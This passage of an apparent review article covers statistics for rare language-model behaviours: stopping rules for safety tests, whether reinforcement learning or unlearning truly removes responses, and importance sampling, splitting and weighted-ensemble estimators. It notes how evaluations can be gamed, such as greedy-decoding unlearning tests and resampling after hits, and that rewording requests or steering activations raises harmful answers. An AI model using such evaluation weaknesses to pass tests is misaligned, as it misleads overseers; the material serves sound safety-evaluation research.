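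An error in s multiplies the bound, while an error in f adds to it. A 10% error in s changes a bound of 0.0003 by about 0.00003, but an error of one percentage point in f is more than thirty times the bound. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and their main illustration uses a limit of 25%.

### Stopping early and adding samples

A test that allows no hits will often fail a model that is safe enough. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule that accepts an event as rarer than 1% if it does not occur in the first 299 trials. An event with a probability of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. A tester who believes the model is safe enough may be tempted to keep sampling after a hit.

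It is safe to depart from the plan by stopping at the first hit and reporting a failure, because no model passes that way. It is also safe to stop at any point in an unbroken run of clean responses. After n clean responses the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is below the true p only when n is large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is less than δ. A clean run must reach the smallest such n before the bound can be too low, and the probability of that is less than δ.

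Sampling further after a hit can raise the error rate. In the earlier example, extending the sample from 299 to 473 responses to dilute one hit raised the rate from 5% to 7.6%. Restarting the count after each hit raises it much more. If the tester dismisses each hit as a fluke and stops at the first 299 clean responses in a row, a behaviour with a probability of exactly 1% passes within 1,000 responses about 37% of the time. If the tester keeps sampling without limit, the behaviour is certain to pass eventually.

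A tester who wants a second chance can plan for it by splitting δ between two tests. For a limit of 1%, the model could pass if the first 368 responses are clean, or if the first 555 contain at most one hit. A behaviour with a true rate of 1% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing each test, so the total error is at most 5%.

A confidence sequence extends this idea to a check after every response. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version in which the nth check gets an error allowance of

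δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These allowances add up to δ over an endless series of checks, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends such sequences for testers who pay for each query and want to stop as soon as an estimate is accurate enough.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a tighter version to repeated responses to one prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate stays within

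√(ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n))

of the true rate at every n. The procedure stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. With a limit of 1% and δ at 0.05, it needs about 32,300 clean responses, compared with 299 for the fixed test. Much of the difference comes from the underlying inequality, which makes no use of the fact that hits are rare. An interval of the same type for a single planned sample size would already need about 18,400. Ray and Thakkar use a sequence that adapts to the observed variance, so it narrows faster when there are few hits.

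Some methods also let earlier results decide what to sample next. Ray and Thakkar do this by keeping a separate bound for each region of inputs and weighting it by the region's known probability. Without such an adjustment, the sample can become unrepresentative. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a decision to stop may be invalid if test items are chosen adaptively or the model drifts during the test. It also notes that Inspect does not shuffle test items by default. If a test lists 500 questions about cooking before any about explosives, a tester who stops early may have a bound that applies only to cooking.

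### A changed model needs a new test

Suppose 10,000 responses contain one invented legal citation, and the developer retrains the model to prevent it. The other 9,999 responses are clean, but they came from the old model, which had a different output distribution, so the tester has to start sampling again. Ray and Thakkar make the same point about ordinary software, where a repaired program may still need a certificate for any remaining failures. The tester must also start again if the developer changes the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model).

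Old samples would still be useful if the developer could prove that the change was small. If no response became more than twice as probable, then p at most doubled. If the retraining moved a total probability of d from some responses to others, p rose by at most d. But preserving a bound of 0.0003 would require d to be about that small, and ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee that.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared a base model with three retrained versions by drawing eight new responses from each model to each of the same 200 prompts. Reusing prompts makes a comparison more precise because the same prompts tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out. But if the developer used those prompts to guide the retraining, they are no longer a random sample of the prompts the tester cares about, and a bound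 for the retrained model requires fresh prompts.

Repeated repair and testing can let a bad model pass, even with fresh samples each time. If every version has a rate of exactly 1% and the tester draws 299 new responses from each, about one version in twenty passes by luck. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is just over half. A developer who expects to test up to ten versions can divide δ by ten. Each version must then produce 528 clean responses instead of 299.

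## Has training removed a response or only made it rarer?

To see whether retraining has stopped a behaviour, a developer has to sample the new model. Suppose the old model gave a dangerous answer 12 times in 10,000 samples, and the new model never gives it in another 10,000. The answer has almost certainly become rarer, because if its rate had not changed, all 12 would come from the old model in only about one in 4,000 such tests. But the new model could still give it as often as once in 3,300 responses, and no number of samples without it would show that it is gone.

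Most research on this question concerns abilities that training is meant to strengthen, such as solving mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about whether training teaches a model new solutions or only makes solutions it could already produce more common.

### Counting success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a question that the model solves with probability p, it is

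pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average pass@k over a set of questions, so two models can have the same pass@1 and very different values at higher k. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k. A model that solves every question in half of its attempts also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

To estimate pass@k, a tester draws n samples per question, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. The estimate for that question is

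1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain no correct sample. Any k of the samples would have made a fair test with k attempts. The formula averages over all of these possible tests, so it is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. With eight samples, one of them correct, and k = 4, half of the 70 possible choices include the correct sample, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of one in eight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 41%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

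### What reinforcement learning gains and loses

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts questions and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the successful responses more probable and the failed ones less probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models they started from usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the results on 821 mathematics problems held back from training were:

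| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly draws on responses the base model could already produce. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and one trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. They also calculated the probability the base model assigned to each token in a trained model's responses, and found that the responses resembled ones the base model would tend to write. This is weaker evidence, since it comes from two problems and does not show how often the base model would reach a correct answer.

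They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model did better than its base model at every k they tested. They argue the methods differ because reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model itself produces, and responses that stray far from its usual patterns are mostly nonsense.

Wu and colleagues give the trained model and its reference model the same number of attempts at each question, then sort the questions into four categories: both models solve it at least once (preservation), only the trained model does (expansion), only the reference model does (shrinkage), or neither does (out of support). They used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in most mathematics comparisons, and 1,024 or 2,048 in most other subjects.

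One of the trained models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning. It solved 48 questions that its reference model did not, and failed to solve 175 that the reference model did. Both models solved another 2,388 questions, and neither solved the remaining 793.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, had argued that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach. They held that the pattern Yue and colleagues found is limited to specialised subjects in which the base model was already well trained. (Four of the ProRL authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*) Some of Wu and colleagues' results support this argument. Of the 48 gained questions, 39 were outside mathematics. On a puzzle about colouring a network of 20 points, an earlier version of ProRL solved 88% of the questions on the first attempt and its reference model solved none.

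But the reference model solved 41% of those puzzles within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. A tester who stopped at eight attempts would have thought the ability almost entirely new, but most of the difference had gone by 4,096. On another puzzle, the trained model still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts. That puzzle requires answers in a strict data format. Wu and colleagues suggest that some gains may come from following the format more reliably, although they had already cleaned up many badly formatted answers.

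### How much of the change is chance

A question can count as "lost" or "gained" even if training changes nothing. If a model solves it with probability 1/n, n samples include at least one success about 63% of the time. If we draw n samples twice from the same model, one set will include a success and the other won't 46.5% of the time (2 × 0.632 × 0.368). This happens about 10% of the time if the success probability is 3/n, and almost never if it is 10/n. Either label is therefore unreliable for a single question if the model's success probability is near 1/n.

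The pass@k estimator does not help here. When k equals n, it gives one if any sample was correct and zero otherwise, which is the same yes-or-no label. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve, where the base models' advantage is greatest.

The total can still be informative. If no question's probability had changed, each disagreement would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so gains and losses should split like tosses of a fair coin. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, 223 questions changed category, and chance would give about 112 losses, with a standard deviation of 7.5. The actual number was 175. Applying the same test to Wu and colleagues' other counts gives a mixed picture:

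| Trained model | Gained | Lost | How often chance alone gives a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | less than once in a trillion |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | less than once in a million |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 | about once in 300 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 | about once in 90 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 83 | 104 | about once in 7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 16 | 23 | about once in 3 |

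Losses outnumbered gains for every model, as Wu and colleagues report, but for the last two rows the difference could easily be luck. The fall in Yue and colleagues' table is harder to attribute to luck. The model solved about 43 fewer problems, and even if all 821 problems were as unstable as possible, the standard deviation of that difference would be only 20.

When losses far outnumber gains, this shows that training made success less likely on many borderline questions, but not which ones, or that any solution is gone. Of ProRL's 175 losses, 113 were outside mathematics, where most questions had at most 2,048 attempts. After 2,048 failures, the trained model's chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.15%.

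For a single question, the number of successes is more useful than the label. If the reference model succeeds once and the trained model never does, there is no evidence of a change. If both models make the same number of attempts, five successes before training and none after would happen by chance once in 32 times. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the questions that training lost alongside the final score, and notes that estimates of what the base model can solve are noisy.

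Sampling noise is a particular problem when researchers follow only the problems that a model failed at first. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. New attempts would have solved some of these even without training. A problem with a success probability of 1/256 has a 37% chance of being failed in all 256 attempts, and a 63% chance of being solved at least once in a new set of 256. Chen and colleagues analyse sampling noise in an appendix, but their experiment controlling what the model trained on is stronger evidence.

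### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With thousands of attempts, a model may also reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 99.97% chance of giving the right answer to a given problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Models do not guess uniformly, and ProRL's reference model still missed two of the 30 problems from 2024 after that many attempts, but some of the 28 it solved may have been lucky guesses.

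Yue and colleagues checked this by hand, reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model gave at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Most of these successes were therefore genuine, though the sample is small.

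*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion by counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every k. A plausible reason is that base models vary their answers more and so reach more correct answers by luck. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers were much less varied than its reference model's. However, the judge of the reasoning can also make mistakes.

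The pattern also appears in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, so guessing cannot explain the whole pattern. On one set of programming problems, an earlier version of ProRL gained solutions to 10 and lost solutions to 21.

### Whether the losses are avoidable

In principle, rewarding correct answers need not cost anything. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised update that gives every correct response to a question w times its former weight and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the original chance of success is c, the new chance is

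wc / (1 − c + wc)

This is never lower than c when w is at least one, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. If c is one in 10,000 and w is 100, the new chance is about 1%. A thousand attempts would have solved the question about 10% of the time before the update, and would almost always solve it afterwards. The question would count as newly solved, although the update only made existing responses more common. Much of the disagreement about whether training extends what a model can solve therefore depends on how rare a solution must be before training to count as new.

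Real training works from a few sampled responses and changes parameters that affect every question. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren et al., 2025) shows how this concentrates probability on the most likely token. The model samples that token most often, so it gets most of the reward for correct responses. When a less likely token leads to a wrong answer, training lowers its probability, and the most likely token gains the most probability as a result. Suppose a solution starts with a token whose probability is 10%. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts includes it is 88%. If training lowers the token's probability to 0.1%, that chance falls to 2%.

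Peng and colleagues changed the training to share the reward among several likely tokens and to penalise the top token more heavily when it led to a wrong answer. On one seven-billion-parameter model, this raised average pass@1 by 17.6 percentage points and pass@256 by 4.1 points over the base model.

Chen and colleagues blame the choice of training questions. Training typically uses eight attempts per question. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success is one in eight, which makes success within 256 attempts practically certain. Further training on that question can hardly raise its pass@256, but can still narrow the range of responses. When Chen and colleagues trained only on questions with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult question sets. Their full method, which uses the number of successes on each question to decide how much to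 train on it, matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four sets they tested. The gain was under half a point on three of the sets, and the ten-point gain on the fourth came from three problems out of 30.

Training on questions that the model always fails is difficult because there is no correct response to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such questions need some outside structure before the model can learn anything from reward. Chen and colleagues instead penalised the wrong responses, which moves probability towards responses the model has not yet tried. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve but causes it to forget easier ones, so the total may not show the improvement.

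Longer training may also help. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that reach shrinks at first, while training reinforces responses that are already likely, and can expand later, when training starts reinforcing less likely ones. Wu and colleagues saw no recovery in a 300-step run. On a set of olympiad problems, losses grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at the end, while gains fell from 13 to 5. That run may have been too short to test the idea.

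Evidence from the models' internals is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the output distribution but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors.

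### When training is meant to remove knowledge

Unlearning means training a model to forget something, such as private data or a copyrighted book. Tests of unlearning have usually used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so produces only one answer. A developer could pass such a test by making the unwanted answer the second most probable.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample many answers instead. When each answer either leaks the information or does not, they use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of a leak. For partial leaks, they score each answer from zero to one and bound the probability of a score above x by

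share of samples scoring above x + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

where α is the permitted chance of error, called δ elsewhere. This holds for every x at once but is much looser. With 1,024 clean samples at 95% confidence, it gives 3.8%, compared with 0.3% for the yes-or-no version.

Greedy decoding suggested that a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter had lost the knowledge, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on leakage was above 10%. Actual leakage could be lower than the bound, so the correct answers are better evidence of a leak.

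Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how leakage grows with repeated attempts. Their score, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. For yes-or-no scores it is pass@k under another name, with a leak counted as a success. They drew 200 answers per question about fictional authors from several versions of a small Llama model, and used a trained classifier to decide whether each answer implied the true one:

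| Version of the model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 89% |
| Unlearned with NPO, a widely used method | 21% | 75% |
| Retrained without the information | 17% | 62% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 11% | 55% |
| Unlearned with RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the retrained model in the third row complicates this. It never saw the information, yet within 128 attempts it appeared to leak the answer to 62% of the questions, presumably through guesses and mistakes by the classifier. In another of their tests, on news articles, a model retrained without the relevant article correctly answered in one of 64 attempts that bus route 666 would become route 669. An unlearned model should therefore be compared with a retrained model, not with zero leakage. At k = 128,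 NPO leaks somewhat more than the retrained model, and BLUR-NPO somewhat less.

RULE's score is far below the baseline, so RULE does more than remove the model's knowledge. It repeatedly samples the model during training, finds answers that leak the information, and trains the model against those too. This also suppresses correct guesses. RULE trains on questions about the information it is meant to remove, so the model may not score as low on other questions.

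Scholten and colleagues proposed making the model's answers about forgotten topics less varied, so that sampled answers would rarely differ from the greedy one. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the main part of this remedy to NPO, leak@128 was 76%, no better than with NPO alone.

Leakage is sometimes low only because of the decoding settings or damage to the model. With strict truncation (top-p at 0.2), leakage on the questions about fictional authors barely rose with k, even at temperature 1, but it rose sharply when top-p was 1. On questions about hazardous biology, a model unlearned with NPO leaked nothing in its written answers because it produced gibberish.

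Scholten and colleagues' bounds also apply only to the prompts they sampled from. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests unlearned models with repeated sampling and with other ways of recovering knowledge, including repeating key words from the question in the prompt and storing the model's parameters at lower precision. Both changes alter the output distribution, so the bounds do not cover them.

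## Can rare responses be estimated by making them more common?

Many safety tests draw only one response to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied what such tests miss. They sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get round the training. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, and an automated judge flagged the harmful answers.

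| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples, and to more requests beyond that.

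With this many samples, some of the hits could be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave one. But if the false-alarm rate was the same for every model and request, Olmo-3-7B's result implies a rate of at most about one in 50,000, which would explain no more than 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

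The experiment used more than 15 million responses but could not measure probabilities much below one in 10,000. It used naive sampling, drawing responses from the model and counting how many showed the behaviour. If the behaviour has probability p and n responses are sampled, the typical relative error of the estimate is √((1 − p)/(pn)). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p samples, or 100 million for a behaviour with a probability of one in a million. Several newer methods need fewer samples because they make the behaviour more common, then correct for this when calculating its probability.

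### Weighting samples from an altered model

In importance sampling, the tester draws responses from a proposal model, an altered model in which the behaviour is more common. Each flagged response then counts as its probability under the original model, P, divided by its probability under the proposal model, Q:

estimate of p = (1/n) × sum of P(response) / Q(response) over the flagged responses

On average, each flagged response makes up a share Q of the draws and counts P/Q each time, so it adds P to the estimate. These contributions add up to p over all flagged responses, so the estimate is right on average for any proposal model that can produce every flagged response the original can.

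Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of two bad answers:

| Response | Original model | Proposal model | Weight if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | – |
| Bad answer A | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Bad answer B | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

In 500 draws from the proposal model, about 250 are bad answers. Each has a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/500, or 0.001, which is the true probability. Its typical relative error is 4.5%. Naive sampling would need about 500,000 draws to match that error.

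This proposal model works so well because it makes both bad answers 500 times more common, so they have the same weight. The ideal proposal model would produce only bad answers, in their original proportions, but constructing it would require already knowing p. Real proposal models raise the probability of some bad answers more than others. These differences also build up over a long response, because its weight is the product of one ratio for each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at every token, the weight of a 200-token response differs from 1 by a factor of about 17,000.

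Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by altering the original model's activations so that it refuses less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also more uneven weights. They limit the unevenness by mixing the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, the proposal and original models assign the same probabilities, so later tokens don't affect the weight. They choose the settings in a trial on a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal model for every request.

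Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 naive samples, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also tested 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two other faults, flattering the user and making up facts. Importance sampling did at least as well as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the fault was rarer.

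These comparisons can't check the smallest estimates. A single hit in 10,000 samples gives a reference value of one in 10,000, but the Clopper–Pearson interval around it runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The main comparison also leaves out requests that had no hits in the naive samples. A request whose true probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000 is therefore included only if it gets a hit by chance, which makes its reference value at least ten times too high.

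Angell and colleagues also used this method to measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing their meaning. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 0.0015 for the worst of the 25. Only the second figure is large enough to confirm by naive sampling. For a subset of 100 requests, they drew 100 new samples for each original and each worst rewording. With the rewordings, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore weak evidence about how a model answers other wordings of the same request.

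### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A tester can also break a rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly likely. If every response that passes a high threshold must first pass some lower ones, then

p = P(passes the 1st) × P(passes the 2nd, given the 1st) × … × P(passes the last, given the one before)

Splitting, or subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies the probability of each step given the ones before it. A tester can easily measure a probability of 0.1, and six such steps give one in a million.

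Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to study responses that run on far too long. Their method, RARETRAP, starts with 1,000 artificial prompts of 40 tokens, generated from random numbers by a fixed procedure. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens. RARETRAP kept the 100 prompts that produced these responses and changed them slightly at random to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that brought the response below 492 tokens. A tenth of the responses to the new set of 1,000 prompts reached 1,022 tokens. Repeating the process gave a third threshold of 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the final set reached the target of 6,000. Multiplying the fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about one in 4,300, from 3,700 responses.

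In the ideal case, 1,000 independent samples estimate a step with a probability of 0.1 with a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The squared errors of the steps approximately add up, so six such steps give 0.054, which is a relative error of about 23%. The six steps take 6,000 samples and together have a probability of one in a million. Naive sampling would need 1/(0.000001 × 0.054), or about 18.5 million samples, to estimate that probability equally well.

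In practice the error is larger than the ideal formula predicts, because the samples after the first step are altered copies of a few survivors and so resemble one another. *SCARCE* gives an example that uses 20,000 samples at each of five steps to estimate a probability of one in 100,000. Under the ideal formula, 4,500 samples per step would be enough for a 10% error, so the extra samples leave room for this resemblance.

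Splitting also needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to the behaviour. Length is an obvious score for overlong responses, but many failures have no obvious score. If the failure is deleting a database, for example, the runs that leave it intact may all look equally safe. *SCARCE* tries to learn a score from the internal representations of known failures and normal cases. The score that worked best for misclassified images did worse on attempts to get round a language model's safety training, so a tester may need to find a new score for each problem.

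### Copying the most promising partial responses

A tester can also apply splitting while the model is generating its responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim invented in 1996 for simulating how proteins bind to each other. The original model still generates every token, and the method only changes which partial responses are continued.

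The method begins with N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and extends them all to a checkpoint. It then sorts the partial responses into bins by how likely they seem to end in the behaviour. For the next round, it draws about the same number of partial responses from each bin, with probability proportional to their weight, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the draws. After the last checkpoint, the estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the behaviour.

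Suppose there are eight partial responses, each with a weight of 1/8, and seven look harmless while one looks suspicious. Each bin gets four places, so the method makes four copies of the suspicious response, each with a weight of 1/32, and draws four responses from the harmless seven, each with a weight of 7/32. If only one response ends badly and it is a suspicious copy, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%. With eight naive samples, the smallest possible estimate above zero is 12.5%.

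The estimate is right on average no matter how the bins are chosen. If a partial response has weight w in a bin with total weight W and k places, it receives kw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/k, so the copies' total weight is w on average.

The choice of bins does affect how widely the estimates scatter. Liu and colleagues prove that for large N the variance of the estimate is σ²/N. At each checkpoint, every bin adds

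(π² / α) × (U + V)

to σ². Here π is the bin's probability under the model and α is its share of the places. V measures how much the responses in the bin differ in their chance of ending badly, and U measures how much that chance will typically shift before the next checkpoint. The method beats naive sampling only if σ² is below p(1 − p). Good bins put most of the uncertainty where π is small and α is large. With bad bins, the method takes places away from common partial responses and gains nothing in return.

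Liu and colleagues first sort partial responses into bins using the model's internal representations, because after a few words there is usually little for the detector to score. These representations can contain signs of how the response will continue. At a later checkpoint, they switch to binning by the detector's score.

They first tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to flag toxic ones. For one opening, about a million naive samples put the probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run below used 14,336 samples:

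| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation of single runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that gave zero | Efficiency compared with naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, best bins | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
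| Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

The efficiency is the variance of naive sampling divided by the method's variance, with the same number of samples for both. Liu and colleagues give it only for their own method, and the last two figures come from applying the same calculation to the others. Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns to predict how likely a partial response is to end in the behaviour and uses that prediction to steer generation.

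Liu and colleagues emphasise that the averages are close to the reference value, with errors as low as 1% for some bins. This closeness is mostly luck, because the reference is based on about 13 hits, which gives it a relative error of about 28%, and the average of some 40 runs is about as uncertain. The scatter of single runs is more informative, since a tester would normally do only one. Even with the best bins, this scatter is larger than the quantity being estimated. Because no estimate can be below zero, many runs come out too low and a few far too high. The method's clearest advantage here is that it rarely returns zero, which naive sampling would do about 84% of the time.

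They also tested three types of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. For the rarest behaviour, which had a probability of 0.25%, the standard deviation was 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 0.16 for naive sampling. For the other two, which had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, the standard deviation was no smaller than for naive sampling. There were only five runs of each, so these comparisons are rough.

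Weighted Ensemble is also more accurate when the tester changes the definition of the behaviour and reuses the old samples. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the behaviour about six times as common. The Weighted Ensemble estimates were within 15% of the new reference value. Estimates from the two methods that use a proposal were about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on responses that met the original definition.

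### What each method needs and how far it has been checked

The kind of importance sampling Angell and colleagues use requires the model's weights. Weighted Ensemble needs the model's internal representations for the best bins, but a tester who can only make the model continue a partial response can use the score-based version. Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which several of the same researchers introduced earlier in 2026, also relies on a proposal distribution. The tests above used the 2024 version instead, so they provide no evidence of the 2026 method's accuracy.

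RARETRAP needs only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models. However, it estimates how often its artificial prompts lead to a behaviour, not how often one prompt does. Generating the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, so Eshra and colleagues advise against reading the estimates as rates in ordinary use. In four cases they compared RARETRAP with naive sampling, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

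Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough checks at very low probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train a copy of the model to make the event more common, and penalise it for departing from the original's probabilities. The method needs the model's weights and a signal that rises smoothly as the event becomes more likely, but no examples of the event.

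Estimates as low as one in a billion were mostly checked using a simple event, the appearance of a particular token. For each ordinary response, a tester can add up the probability that the model gave to the token at each step, stopping if it appears. The average of this total is exactly the probability that the token appears, so even responses without the token contribute information. A tester worried about a single token could use this shortcut directly, but there is no such shortcut for behaviours that depend on the meaning of a whole response.

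In the small model GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average across 60 token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Training each proposal model took another 38,400 responses. Even counting these, the method was over 800 times more efficient than naive sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. When three tokens had to appear in any order, it was at most 11 times more efficient. For the most common of those events, with a probability of 0.7%, naive sampling was about 150 times more efficient because it needed no training.

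In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues used 8 million generations to study much rarer responses, with properties they estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. They repeatedly made small changes to existing responses and favoured the responses with higher scores. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their token events, it worked for moderately rare events but found none rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that small changes rarely turn one response into a very different one. The method may do better on properties that vary gradually, such as readability, but there is no independent check of its smallest estimates.

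### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible responses for a lower bound on p that is certain rather than just likely. At each step, the search extends the most promising partial response, taking into account its probability and how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles those of known harmful responses. When the detector flags a partial response, the search adds its probability to a running total and moves on, since every continuation also counts as harmful. The flagged branches don't overlap, so the total can't exceed p as long as the detector is right. If the search misses harmful branches, the bound is looser but still valid.

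The earlier lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4 came from a search limited to 1,000 tokens. Sampling with the same limit produced only about a dozen responses, so its upper bound was 0.264, 13 orders of magnitude higher. For a similar request to the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the lower and upper bounds were about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.052.

The lower bound applies to a model that samples from its ten most probable tokens at each step, because the search uses the probabilities from that truncated distribution. It may not hold without truncation, because Nazeri and colleagues don't specify whether they rescale the ten probabilities to add up to one. Rescaling would make every branch look more probable than it is without truncation. If the top ten tokens have 90% of the probability at each step, rescaling makes a branch of ten tokens look almost three times as probable, and one of 128 tokens about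 700,000 times. If the probabilities aren't rescaled, the total is a valid lower bound with or without truncation.

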